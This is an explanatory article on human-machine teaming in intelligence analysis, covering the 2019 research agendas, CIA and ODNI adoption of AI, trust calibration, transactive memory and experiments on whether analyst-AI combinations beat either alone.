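# Human-machine teams in intelligence analysis: trust, the timing of explanations and models of analyst behaviour

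## Intelligence analysis and the research agenda for machine teammates

In human-machine teaming for intelligence analysis, analysts and AI systems work together on the questions that governments put to their intelligence agencies. Analysts turn collected information into judgements for decision-makers, usually under uncertainty. AI systems increasingly search and summarise that information, propose hypotheses and draft text. A machine teammate would go further by sharing a goal with people, depending on them as they depend on it, and adapting to what they do. Two American documents from 2019 laid out much of the research needed to build one. A Defense Department workshop report covered human-machine teaming in general, and a survey by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, covered intelligence analysis in particular. Both came before the agencies began to adopt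 general-purpose language models.

### What an analyst does

Decision-makers cannot observe most of what they need to know. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, therefore describes intelligence as a delegation in which the decision-maker hands over both the sensing and the sense-making. Case officers recruit sources, satellites photograph missile sites, and agencies intercept the messages of people planning attacks.

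Textbooks usually place the analyst in the middle of an "intelligence cycle" of collection, processing, analysis, production and dissemination. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* traces the cycle's popularity to the years just after the Second World War, when information was scarce, and argues that AI is a reason to rethink the cycle, not merely to speed it up.

Chapter 7 of the National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) breaks the analyst's part of the work into steps. For example, an analyst might cover a country whose army may be about to move against its president. She keeps a list of important questions, such as who commands the garrison in the capital, and revises it as colleagues, policymakers and events raise new ones. Her search routines bring in more reports than she can read, so she filters them by her own rules and reads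 what is left. She judges how accurate each report is, considers what it could mean and looks for connections with what she already knows. An unexplained troop movement, for instance, could be part of a coup, an exercise or a parade. Researchers use the term "sensemaking" for this cycle of finding information, fitting it to hypotheses and revising them. She usually has time to pursue only a few of the questions she could ask about the material.

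An analyst's product is a judgement that includes a statement of its uncertainty. US analytic practice states likelihood separately from confidence, because a judgement that a coup is unlikely can rest on ample reporting or on almost none. The analyst also has to set out the information behind the report so that other analysts and policymakers can follow the reasoning. She coordinates the text with colleagues, revises it and defends it against edits, including any reasoning a machine supplied.

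### Why the work is hard to study

An experiment on a decision aid normally needs a right answer to score against. A biopsy can confirm or refute a radiologist's reading, but intelligence questions often have no comparable check. The archive that would show what a foreign leader intended may not open for forty years, if ever. A correct warning can also prompt action that prevents the event it predicted.

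Forecasting tournaments get round the problem by choosing questions that settle. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded five academic groups over four years to forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 October 2011. The groups were graded by the Brier score, which for each question adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome:

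BS = Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the probability given to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who gives 0.70 to an event that then happens scores (0.70 − 1)² + (0.30 − 0)² = 0.18. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 2. The method works well for yes-or-no questions with a closing date. It cannot grade explanations of why a government acted as it did, which make up a large part of what analysts write.

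Another difficulty is that terrorists and coups are rare, and people who search for rare things tend to miss them. In laboratory studies of breast screening and baggage inspection that the National Academies committee reviewed, observers missed targets more often and stopped searching sooner when targets were rare. A machine avoids these lapses, but most of its alarms can still be false. Breast cancer turns up in about 3 to 5 of every 1,000 women screened in North America. If 4 of 1,000 women have cancer, a detector that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will raise about 100 false alarms and 3 or 4 true ones, so fewer than 4 alarms in 100 are right. An analyst who receives such a list may well stop reading it. Experiments with realistic rates also need a very large number of trials to produce even a handful of hits.

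Secrecy keeps most outside researchers from seeing the reports, search logs and finished products, so they have to use public or invented material or borrow results from other occupations. The committee drew on studies of aircraft navigation and production facilities to discuss overreliance on automation, and left open whether the same errors occur in the more fluid work of analysis. The same uncertainty applies to every result from medicine, aviation or laboratory games used in place of missing evidence on analysts.

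### The Defense Department workshop

The Pentagon's Basic Research Office held a workshop on human-machine teaming in Arlington, Virginia, on 16 and 17 July 2019, with 21 researchers from AI, robotics, cognitive science, psychology and neuroscience. In their report, *Future Directions in Human Machine Teaming Workshop*, the three chairs, Laird, Ranganath and Gershman (2019), started from the view that intelligent machines were still tools. They gave the example of a user who asked Apple's voice assistant, Siri, to play a good song and was told that it could find no song called "A Good Song".

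Small groups at the workshop worked through scenarios that included naval maintenance, disaster rescue and several kinds of intelligent assistant. One was an "intel" assistant that would understand context, ask questions to fill gaps in its knowledge, and supply relevant information when the user needed it. The scenario takes up only a few lines, and the list of attendees includes nobody from an intelligence agency. The workshop produced a general scientific agenda that others have to adapt for analysts.

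The agenda centres on a framework in which each partner, human or machine, keeps a model of itself, a model of its teammate and a model of the team. The first two cover beliefs, desires, intentions and capabilities; the third covers the team's shared desires and intentions. These models guide what the partners perceive, communicate and do together. Laird and colleagues give the example of people cooking a meal, who agree on the menu, divide the dishes and announce when they will need a particular pot. Partners with good models of each other need to talk less, because each can predict much of what the other will do next.

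An intelligence analyst's mental model of a machine is her working idea of what it can do, how it works and where it fails. She may know, for instance, that the system finds documents well but confuses people with similar names. The machine's counterpart is an analyst model, an often computational description that predicts what an analyst will notice, infer or do next. Common ground is the knowledge that partners share and know they share.

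The participants sorted the research into four topics and gave each a near and a far horizon, counted from 2019.

| Topic | What it covers | In 5–10 years | In 10–20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human capabilities | How people understand situations, learn from single events and juggle goals | Ways to study language and thought outside the laboratory | Computational models that put directed questions to human teammates |
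| Human models of machines | What people must know about a machine to work with it and trust it | Machines that explain their behaviour in simple tasks; studies of how explanation affects trust | Explanations suited to the teammate's needs in complex tasks as well |
| Machine capabilities | Perception, communication, planning, learning | Extended dialogue about a task; computational models of joint attention and perspective-taking | Communication that takes account of the specific setting and earlier exchanges |
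| Machine models of humans | Which aspects of a person a machine must represent, and how accurately | Personal models for specific tasks, updated during the task | Models of a person that carry over from task to task |

The report calls for experiments to identify "the factors needed to build and maintain human trust in the machine". Laird and colleagues ask narrower questions: what a person must know about a machine's inner workings beyond its intentions, when more of that information does harm, and how a team can repair trust after a violation. Trust here means a person's willingness to depend on a machine when a mistake would have consequences. Reliance is the observable act of using or following a machine's output. It can occur without trust. For example, an analyst with an hour until her deadline may use a summary she doubts.

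The participants wanted experiments to settle "when and what the machine should explain", so that the person "can maintain a valid model of its teammate". An explanation is a machine's account of why it produced an output, what evidence it used and how uncertain it is. Explanation timing is whether this comes before, during or after the analyst's own judgement, and whether the machine offers it or the analyst asks for it. An explanation would fail the participants' purpose if it made an analyst more willing to accept outputs but no better at predicting the machine's mistakes.

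The third request is for "teaming studies on perspective taking, joint attention, and cooperation and coordination". Joint attention means that two partners attend to the same thing and each knows that the other does. Perspective taking means working out what a partner can see, knows, believes or wants when this differs from one's own view. A system that took the analyst's perspective would recognise that she has not read yesterday's intercept, or has no clearance to read it. Laird and colleagues considered these abilities to be outside the standard areas of AI research. They left open how much a machine needs to model about a person. In some tasks the person's goals might be enough, while in others the machine might have to predict movements to a fraction of a second.

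### The National Academies' survey and the AIM strategy

The National Academies committee wrote directly for the intelligence agencies. It imagined a "human–machine ecosystem" in which analysts work with partly autonomous AI agents and simpler sensors and tools. The system would learn from an analyst's searches, recommend material and alert two analysts whose enquiries overlap. The analyst and the system would form hypotheses together. The analyst would rate them, and the system would look for evidence for and against the leading ones. Once the analyst had chosen a working hypothesis, the system would draft the report for her review.

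The committee divided the research into four domains. *Human capacities* covers the limits of attention and memory, and how interruptions harm performance. *Human–machine interaction* covers the rules for exchanging information between people and machines, including how to present data and how to combine human and automated forecasts. *Human–technology teaming* extends the study of human teams to teams that include machines. *Human–system integration* means fitting technology to people, tasks and organisations from the start of design.

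In Conclusion 7-1 the committee held that an effective ecosystem requires developers to build findings from the social and behavioural sciences into the technology, and that research must move beyond one person with one machine to many agents in a complex team. Conclusion 7-2 lists seven goals for that research:

- improve data visualisation by studying how people extract meaning from displays;
- learn how information travels and gets filtered in scattered teams, and how to balance AI search against restrictions on access;
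- develop forecasting that combines human judgement with automated analysis;
- apply tools from neuroscience to the study of workload;
- examine what constant monitoring of analysts does to their privacy and work habits;
- work out how to assemble mixed teams, divide tasks among them and measure their performance;
- write guidelines for communication that limit the harm from interruptions and multitasking.

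This list does not include joint attention or perspective-taking, although the committee asked elsewhere in the chapter how much AI team members need to know about their human counterparts. The committee was more concrete about timing than the workshop. It asked whether the AI should offer its information "before, during, or after the human's initial decision", and expected different rules to produce different outcomes. It also saw problems with both too little trust, which leaves a good system unused, and too much, which leads people to miss its failures. Researchers usually aim for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the machine's reliability on the case at hand.

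In 2019 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, published *The AIM Initiative*, a strategy for "augmenting intelligence using machines". Its premise was that data were growing exponentially and the workforce was not. It cites an official estimate that, at the current pace of growth, processing all imagery would take more than 8 million imagery analysts by 2037. ODNI set four investment objectives: digital foundations, rapid adoption of commercial AI for narrow tasks, work on assurance and on combining several kinds of data, and, in the long term, basic research on sense-making. As part of that basic research, it called for shared models as "the basis for trust between human and machine teams". This is close to the workshop's framework, but ODNI scheduled it last, after the adoption of commercial tools.

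### Premises that AI progress has overtaken

Laird and colleagues wrote in 2019 that "general language understanding and production is still beyond the state of the art". They expected that between 2024 and 2029 machines would have simple language skills and do simple planning and reasoning under controlled conditions. One of the next research steps they proposed was for a machine to work out whether "they" means the council or the protesters in a sentence where a council refuses protesters a permit because "they" feared, or advocated, violence. Language models now do this routinely, and they also hold long conversations about a set of documents and write reports from them.

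How this result was achieved matters for the rest of the agenda. Workshop participants saw particular promise in cognitive architectures, programs built on theories of how the human mind is organised. Such a program could contain an explicit model of its teammate that researchers could inspect. Language models learned their abilities from very large bodies of text, and any representation they form of the user is much harder to find and check.

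The National Academies committee wrote that autonomous systems suitable for intelligence analysis might not yet exist. It also cited chess as a task in which people and AI together were far more effective than the best of either alone, an example of what is called complementary performance. Chess no longer supports the claim, because the best engines are now so much stronger than people that a human partner has little to add. Experiments are needed to show whether analysts can improve on a strong machine's performance, and on which tasks.

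The questions about people have stayed more relevant. A machine that writes fluently can still interrupt an analyst at a bad moment, and its fluency is a poor guide to whether it is right.

### AI in the agencies in 2026

American policy now favours faster adoption of AI. In March, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) described work on common policy and standards. In June, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reported a presidential memorandum ordering national security agencies to accelerate their use of AI. The memorandum has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. ODNI's standing directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, governs the AI that the intelligence agencies develop, buy or use. At the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, the cybersecurity chief expects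 AI to do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks, according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Writers within the intelligence profession have adopted the language of teams. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes "Human-AI Teams" that combine machines' computing power with human reasoning and judgement. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the agencies risk becoming obsolete without radical change.

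The CIA has given the most public detail. It counted nearly 140 AI projects in 2017 and more than 300 in 2025. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, its director, Ratcliffe (2026), spoke on 30 June of "widespread adoption of AI" and of taking "smart risks", but insisted that only people can decide which path to follow. He said the agency aims to complete most technology purchases within six months. Previously, up to two years could pass before a security assessment even began. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that the deputy director, Michael Ellis, said on 9 April that the CIA wants several AI vendors so that no single company can constrain it. Neither man discussed the possibility that an analyst's mental model, learned on one company's system, may be wrong for the next.

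Ellis also said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further, describing the report as written with no human involvement. Semafor also quoted him as saying that AI co-workers would be part of all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. According to Defense One, these systems will flag trends for analysts to review, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards and help to draft key judgements, the short statements of a report's conclusions. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

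He said of the planned co-worker, "It won't do the thinking for our analysts". Whether that proves true depends a good deal on when the analyst sees the machine's draft. In the workflow that the National Academies committee imagined, the analyst chose a hypothesis before the machine wrote anything. An analyst who opens a file and finds a key judgement already drafted reads the machine's answer before forming her own.

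## What makes a machine a teammate rather than a tool

In research on human teams, members of a team hold different roles, need each other's work to do their own, and pursue the same goal. This is a stricter test than whether a system does part of an analyst's work, such as drafting key judgements, since a search engine also does part of that work and few analysts would call it a colleague. Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues (2021), in *There is No “AI” in Teams*, also require at least three members, two of them human, because interactions change when a third member joins. They would therefore not count one analyst with one AI system as a team. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, use a definition from management research that accepts teams of two. Both definitions require different roles, mutual dependence and a shared goal.

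### A search engine, an alerting system and an agent

Suppose the analyst watching for a coup types a general's name into a search engine. She depends on it for documents, but it needs only her query and would return the same list whatever her purpose. Carter-Browne and colleagues put voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa in this class, as resources a team can share rather than members of the team.

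An alerting system is closer to a teammate. It watches the roads around the capital's garrison and messages her when more lorries leave than usual, so it has its own role and acts without a prompt. But somebody chose the threshold in advance, and the system cannot tell that the lorries stopped mattering when the garrison's commander fled. Lyons and colleagues class such systems as automation, even when they respond to changes they detect, because a designer or operator has fixed the conditions under which they act. If the system learns from the alerts she dismisses, it begins to depend on her, but only for a yes or no on each alert.

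An agent built on a language model can take on the whole question. It searches the reporting, drafts an assessment and stops to ask the analyst whether she knows of an exercise that would explain a brigade's move. The agent and the analyst therefore depend on each other. Carter-Browne and colleagues ask whether a system has "an independent and shareable view of team goals". The agent would show such a view if the analyst told it to search only army reporting and it pointed out that the presidential guard answers to a different ministry. The test doesn't require deciding whether the agent wants anything, but an agent that asked its questions by rote and ignored the answers would fail it.

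People often still use capable systems as tools. Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, interviewed 14 knowledge workers, 11 of whom used generative AI daily or almost daily. The workers directed the systems, which showed little initiative. This finding may not hold for agents that plan their own searches.

Some psychologists ask instead whether a person experiences the machine as a teammate. In one study that Lyons and colleagues review, about a third of workers said this of technology they considered intelligent. How people experience a machine can differ from what it is able to do. Paro, a robotic baby seal, draws social responses from people but has no autonomy, while a warehouse cart can plan its own work without anyone feeling attached to it. The functional test is more useful for an analyst because her report depends on what the system does with her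 answers.

### Shared mental models

Teammates coordinate more easily when they have similar ideas of their work. Psychologists call these ideas shared mental models. Lyons and colleagues list four things the models can cover: equipment, task, members and the way members interact. In the coup case, the analyst's and agent's models would both need to reflect that satellite images arrive two days late, that the question concerns the next three months, that the agent misreads handwritten orders, and that the analyst decides which sources to believe.

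Models can be similar without being accurate. An analyst and a machine that both overrate the same defector will agree with each other and both be wrong. Carter-Browne and colleagues report that similarity and accuracy both matter for human teams, although by 2010 researchers had studied similarity more.

Team members can share a model without each knowing everything. A machine that forwarded everything it read would leave the analyst with as much to read as before. A machine teammate has to estimate what she already knows and pick out the report that would change her view, ideally before she asks. In human teams, members who volunteer information generally do better than those who wait to be asked.

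Machines have been poor at volunteering the information their teammates need. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which crews of a pilot, a navigator and a sensor operator flew a simulated drone. In some crews, a program built on a theory of human cognition filled one of these roles. Those crews performed as well as all-human novice crews but worse than crews with an expert, and they volunteered less information. The program predates language models, which converse far better, but fluent conversation alone does not enable a machine to identify what information its partner lacks.

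Skill at a task does not make a machine a teammate. *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams* (Stowers, Brady and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, a set of five neural networks that beat champion players at the team video game Dota 2. The networks did worse with human partners because they had learned to play alongside one another. A machine that has practised only with other machines may have a poor model of its human teammates, even if its model of the task is excellent.

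### Transactive memory

Members of a team also need to know different things. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner described transactive memory, in which people divide up what they need to remember and keep track of who knows what. The coup analyst does not need to memorise the president's business interests if she knows that a colleague on the economics desk follows them. Researchers usually measure transactive memory by specialisation (members recognise each other's expertise), credibility (they trust that expertise) and coordination (they divide the work well). A 2010 meta-analysis cited by Carter-Browne and colleagues found that transactive memory was more strongly associated with human teams' performance than shared mental models were.

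To do its part in a team, a machine would need metamemory, which is a record of what it does and does not know, and a lasting record of what its colleagues know. Meske and colleagues conclude that generative AI lacks metamemory and has only a temporary record of its colleagues' knowledge. One interviewee complained that AI "acts as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't". The interviewees learned what the systems were good at, but the systems recognised the interviewees' expertise only for a time.

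Interviewees generally trusted AI to polish text whose content they had already checked, but verified any facts it supplied. This is sensible, though the comparison with people makes people seem more reliable than they are. One interviewee said that whatever a supervisor stated must be true because the supervisor was much smarter. An analyst who accepted a senior colleague's claims in this way would be relying on rank.

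Researchers have begun to measure these partnerships. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a questionnaire by Akgun and Toker that covers the usual three dimensions and also the AI's perceived ability to think and remember. The questionnaire records what users believe, so someone who is confident but mistaken about a system could score highly.

A machine could strengthen a team's memory by pointing an analyst to the right colleague or by spotting a subject that nobody covers. It could also weaken that memory. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), a paper on software developers, argues that people keep track of who knows what by consulting each other, and that they may do this less once an AI has answers. This is a plausible hypothesis for intelligence agencies too. For example, an analyst who asks a machine about the president's companies might get her answer without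 learning that the economics desk has just lost its expert.

### Four roles for the analyst

An analyst needs different things from a machine at different stages of her work. In *Beyond Visual Analytics*, Wenskovitch, Fallon and colleagues (2021) propose four roles for the analyst, each with a matching role for the machine. They derived the roles from existing systems and research and did not test them in an experiment.

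As an *explorer*, the analyst does not yet know what to look for. The machine recommends material, perhaps the garrison's fuel purchases, and explains why. She has to tell it what kind of information she wants and how much, or let it infer this from what she highlights. Its suggestions are likely to limit her search before she has decided its scope. Wenskovitch and colleagues thought machines were far from creative enough to explore alone, but that judgement is out of date now that language models can propose hypotheses.

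The *investigator* has specific questions, such as who signed the order to move the brigade. The machine retrieves answers and shows them beside the evidence she already has. It may also infer her interests and search without being asked. She must reason closely to check each answer, and if the machine follows her interests closely, she may never see a report that would change them.

A *teacher* corrects the machine so that it improves. Wenskovitch and colleagues describe the drawbacks of this role most fully. The analyst has to find out what form of feedback the system can use, then check whether its output is accurate and how it has changed in response. Teaching may not add to her own expertise, as when she trains an image classifier to tell vehicles from trees. Carter-Browne and colleagues add that if managers mark analysts down for the hours they spend training a system, analysts will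 avoid it until somebody else has trained it. And when a system doesn't retain information about its user between sessions, she may have to repeat the same lesson.

As *judge*, the analyst decides whether the evidence supports the conclusion, while the machine looks for bias, conflicting information and lines of inquiry she missed. She must write out her conclusions and evidence to get useful criticism from the machine. She also has to judge the model, although she had no part in training it.

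The analyst gives up some control in all four roles. Wenskovitch and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to understand the situation and step in after automation failed, and struggled more when the automation had been doing more. They suggest telling the person what the machine is about to do, which made people feel more in charge in sensory and movement experiments. Those results don't show whether a preview would help an analyst catch a bad inference.

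### The argument for teammates and its critics

The case for building machines as teammates has six premises:

1. Analysts receive more material than they can read, so machines must do some of the work without step-by-step instructions.
2. The work is interdependent. What a machine should look for depends on the analyst's current hypothesis, and her hypothesis depends on what it finds.
3. People cannot direct an independent partner as they set a dial. They need to know its intentions and be able to talk to it.
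4. Human teams already have ways of doing this, including shared mental models and transactive memory.
5. People respond socially to machines, so these ways of working will carry over.
6. A team that works like this will do better than the analyst or the machine alone.

Lyons and colleagues illustrate the third premise with a pilot who trusts an autopilot as part of the plane's controls, but would balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a human wingman. The pilot can easily check the autopilot, but the drone has to make its own choices, so the pilot needs to know whether it will help and whether it sees the same threats. Intelligence agencies may be moving towards a situation like the one with the drone. *Emergent Intelligence* envisages collection, analysis and dissemination running at the same time, which would leave analysts fewer natural points at which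 to approve a machine's next step.

Critics of the fourth and fifth premises doubt that human teamwork is the right pattern for analysis. Some of its habits exist because people have limited capacity and interests of their own. Colleagues take over each other's work when one is overloaded, but an analyst has little reason to do this for a machine with too many documents to process. Mutual trust reassures people that a partner will not act selfishly, but software arguably has no interests of its own. Other habits, such as catching each other's errors, are useful in both human and human-machine teams. A designer could therefore start with the functions a task requires and look for the best way to supply each one. For example, a shared list of open questions might coordinate the work as well as conversation.

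Carter-Browne and colleagues reject the stronger claim that only people can be teammates, which they consider circular. They agree that a machine need not imitate a person. It can estimate how reliable a colleague is without feeling anything, and it depends on others when it cannot finish without their input. The remaining dispute is largely about how many human habits to copy by default. Part of the critics' case is also out of date. In 2019 it was reasonable to expect machines to fetch material and people to interpret it, so neither could stand in for the other. A machine that can write a full report can take over work from an overloaded analyst, even if she never has to take over work from it.

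The word "teammate" may also lead people to expect too much. Stowers and colleagues note that people tend to judge sufficiently intelligent machines as they judge other people, and look for human qualities that the machines may not have. According to Defense One, the CIA's deputy director expects AI within a decade that he calls an "autonomous mission partner", an even grander term. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Analysts who pass on convincing but wrong hypotheses can spread an illusion of understanding to their colleagues. Carter-Browne and colleagues argue that machines should present themselves as machines and state their limits frankly. That would help, but the danger described in the CIA article comes from confident prose, which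 would remain even if everyone called the system a tool.

Responsibility is the hardest thing to share with a machine. Carter-Browne and colleagues quote the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman: "Only humans are responsible legally and morally". A machine can have duties in a team, but an agency cannot discipline it for a careless judgement. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, on military decisions, proposes that people keep authority over the use of force while machines speed up the work of observing and making sense of events. But making sense of events is the analyst's job, so a commander can be fully accountable for a decision that rests on an assessment no person had time to examine.

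### Delegation as an alternative

Treating the machine's work as delegated makes it clearer who is responsible for what. If intelligence is itself work that decision-makers delegate, as Martin describes it, an analyst who gives a search to a machine is passing on part of a task that was delegated to her. She does not have to regard the machine as a peer, and she is still accountable to the policymaker for the result.

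*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines good delegation as a series of decisions that allocate tasks and also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and intent. Its framework covers both human and AI delegates. An intelligence agency would have to assign these elements separately. It can give a machine the authority to search a database, for example, while accountability stays with the analyst. *AESP* (2026), a proposal for a payment protocol for AI agents, lists nine dimensions of the framework, including monitoring, permissions, verifiable completion and the ability to undo an agent's actions.

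Delegation works best when the analyst can verify that the task has been completed. She can ask for every reported movement of the garrison since March, with sources, and check a sample, but she can't check a prediction about whether the army will turn on the president in the same way. Delegation also assumes that she can specify the task, which she often can't do while she is still exploring. Working out the question may take several exchanges in which the analyst and the machine each change what the other looks for, and the teammate model describes that process better.

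### Whether the team beats its best member

Experiments can test the sixth premise more directly than the others. If H is the analyst's score when working alone, M the machine's and T the team's, complementary performance means that T is greater than both H and M. A weaker result, T greater than H, shows only that the machine helped the analyst. For example, if the analyst scores 70 alone, the machine 80 and the team 76, the analyst has improved with the machine's help, but the team has done worse than the machine alone.

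An invented example shows what a real gain requires. An analyst and a machine each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the analyst makes the final choice when they disagree. Alone, she gets 70 right. The machine gets 80 right in one case and 95 in the other.

| | Machine right on 80 | Machine right on 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | 68 |
| Only the analyst right | 12 | 2 |
| Only the machine right | 22 | 27 |
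| Both wrong | 8 | 3 |
| Disagreements she must settle correctly to beat the machine | 23 of 34 | 28 of 29 |

With the weaker machine, the team would reach 92 if she always chose correctly. If she chose by coin toss, it would reach about 75, five below the machine. With the stronger machine, she has room for only one mistake. Meske and colleagues cite three conditions from Fügener and colleagues that fit these figures: the partners must have complementary skills, recognise them, and have efficient rules for delegating.

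Experiments up to 2023 rarely met those conditions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also fell short of the better of the two on decision tasks, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content than on decisions. An analyst does both kinds of task when she judges whether a coup is likely and then writes the report. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they predate today's models. Stronger AI makes it more common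 for the combination to do worse than the AI alone, unless people contribute something the AI lacks.

Later work shows large benefits for people but does not always test complementarity. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with individuals working without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher and individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, so one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. The study did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show what the people added.

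Meske and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but reduced the knowledge that only humans brought, so larger groups could end up worse off. Intelligence agencies have many analysts partly so that one can catch what another misses. If they all consult the same model, each may make fewer errors, but they may have more of the remaining errors in common.

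## What trust means and when it is warranted

An analyst and a machine together outperform either one alone only if the analyst follows the machine when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Her trust in the machine affects how well she does this. But when researchers report that people trust a system, they may mean that people like it, use it or expect it to be right.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and confidence

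*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions matter. An analyst who has read an intercepted message in full does not need to trust the machine's summary of it, and if nobody will act on the summary, she has little to lose by believing it. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions. In both definitions, trust comes before any action.

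Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action (reliance) if circumstances allow. Circumstances can also lead people to rely on a machine without trusting it, or keep them from relying on one they trust. An analyst short of time may rely on a summary she doubts. Another analyst may trust a program that searches old reporting but always telephone the archivist instead, because the program runs on a separate network and takes twenty minutes to reach.

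A machine's trustworthiness is the degree to which it does what its makers promised or its users require. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of three workshops, treats trustworthiness as also depending on the setting and on the person doing the trusting. A summariser that omits the names of sources may suit an analyst who wants the gist of the day's newspapers but not one who has to cite every claim. The paper also distinguishes distrust, the belief that a machine may act against one's interests, from the mere absence of trust, as when an analyst new to a system has not yet formed a view of it.

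AI researchers use "confidence" to mean a judgement of how likely a particular answer is to be right. An analyst can have confidence in a machine's answer, and the machine can attach its own confidence figure. Intelligence agencies instead use the word to mean how well supported a judgement is. If a system displays "80% confident" next to the statement that a coup is unlikely, an analyst could read the figure as the chance that no coup will happen or as a rating of the reporting behind the statement.

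*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of military AI, defines trust as a person's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to do its tasks. This definition makes trust close to an estimate of accuracy and leaves out the stakes. An analyst could believe a system is 90% accurate and still refuse to base a warning of war on it.

### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

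The usual terms for the ways reliance goes wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who wrote about automation in general. Misuse is relying on a machine too much, so that people stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting a machine that could help. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for how this affects the people still working in it.

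Lee and See connect misuse and disuse of automation to trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's capabilities. Misuse tends to follow when people trust the machine too much, and disuse when they trust it too little. After the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

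Trust should match a system's capability on each kind of task, not only on average. Suppose a system summarises newspaper articles correctly 95% of the time and intercepted phone calls full of slang 65% of the time, and an analyst handles equal numbers of each. If she expects it to be right 80% of the time on everything, she will be correct on average, but she will check too many newspaper summaries and too few phone summaries. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has poor resolution, because a large difference in capability produces little or no difference in trust. They also want trust to be specific to each function of the machine and to respond to changes in capability over time. An analyst's trust in the phone summaries should fall on the day the callers adopt new code words, even if the summaries have been accurate for the past month.

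Lee and See list three kinds of information that could justify a given level of trust in a machine: its performance so far, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. Performance is the most direct evidence, but analysts often lack it for questions that are never resolved. A long record of accurate document searches is also weak evidence of how well the same system forecasts.

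### How researchers measure trust, and why the measures disagree

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust the machine. Two widely used questionnaires have 7 and 12 questions, and some studies use a single line on which people mark a point between no trust and absolute trust. Konaev and colleagues also describe physiological measures, including brain activity and facial expressions, from which researchers try to infer trust.

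Other researchers watch what people do with advice. The *switch rate* covers cases in which a person's first answer differed from the machine's, and gives the share in which she then adopted the machine's answer. For numerical judgements they calculate the *weight of advice*, which is how far she moved as a fraction of the distance to the machine's answer:

W = (final answer − first answer) / (machine's answer − first answer)

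A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely.

Weight of advice and switching can rank people in opposite orders. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a coup at 30%, sees the machine's estimate of 70% and moves to 45%. Her weight of advice is 15/40, or 0.38. Another starts at 48%, sees an estimate of 60% and moves to 51%, a weight of 3/12, or 0.25. The first moved further towards the machine's estimate, but an experiment that records only whether each analyst expects a coup would count only the second as switching, because she crossed 50%. Both measures also require the analyst to answer before seeing the machine's answer, which she can't do if the file she opens already contains a drafted key judgement. Neither measure shows whether moving was wise unless the researcher counts moves towards right and wrong answers separately.

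People's answers to questionnaires about trust can differ from their behaviour, even within one experiment. In *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), 60 students used a joystick to steer a simulated swarm of drones while looking for people in the drones' photographs. A detector announced "Danger" when it registered a person. Students could see only one task at a time, so they lost steering points when they checked the photographs. Three groups used the less reliable version of the detector, which was right on 74% of trials, and each group received different statistics about its accuracy.

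| Statistic the students received | Trust, out of 100 | Reported a threat on an alert without checking | Accepted silence without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all trials the detector got right | 53 | 32% | 47% |
| How often its alerts and its silences were right | 53 | 18% | 84% |
| Share of threats it caught and of empty scenes it passed | 59 | 33% | 38% |

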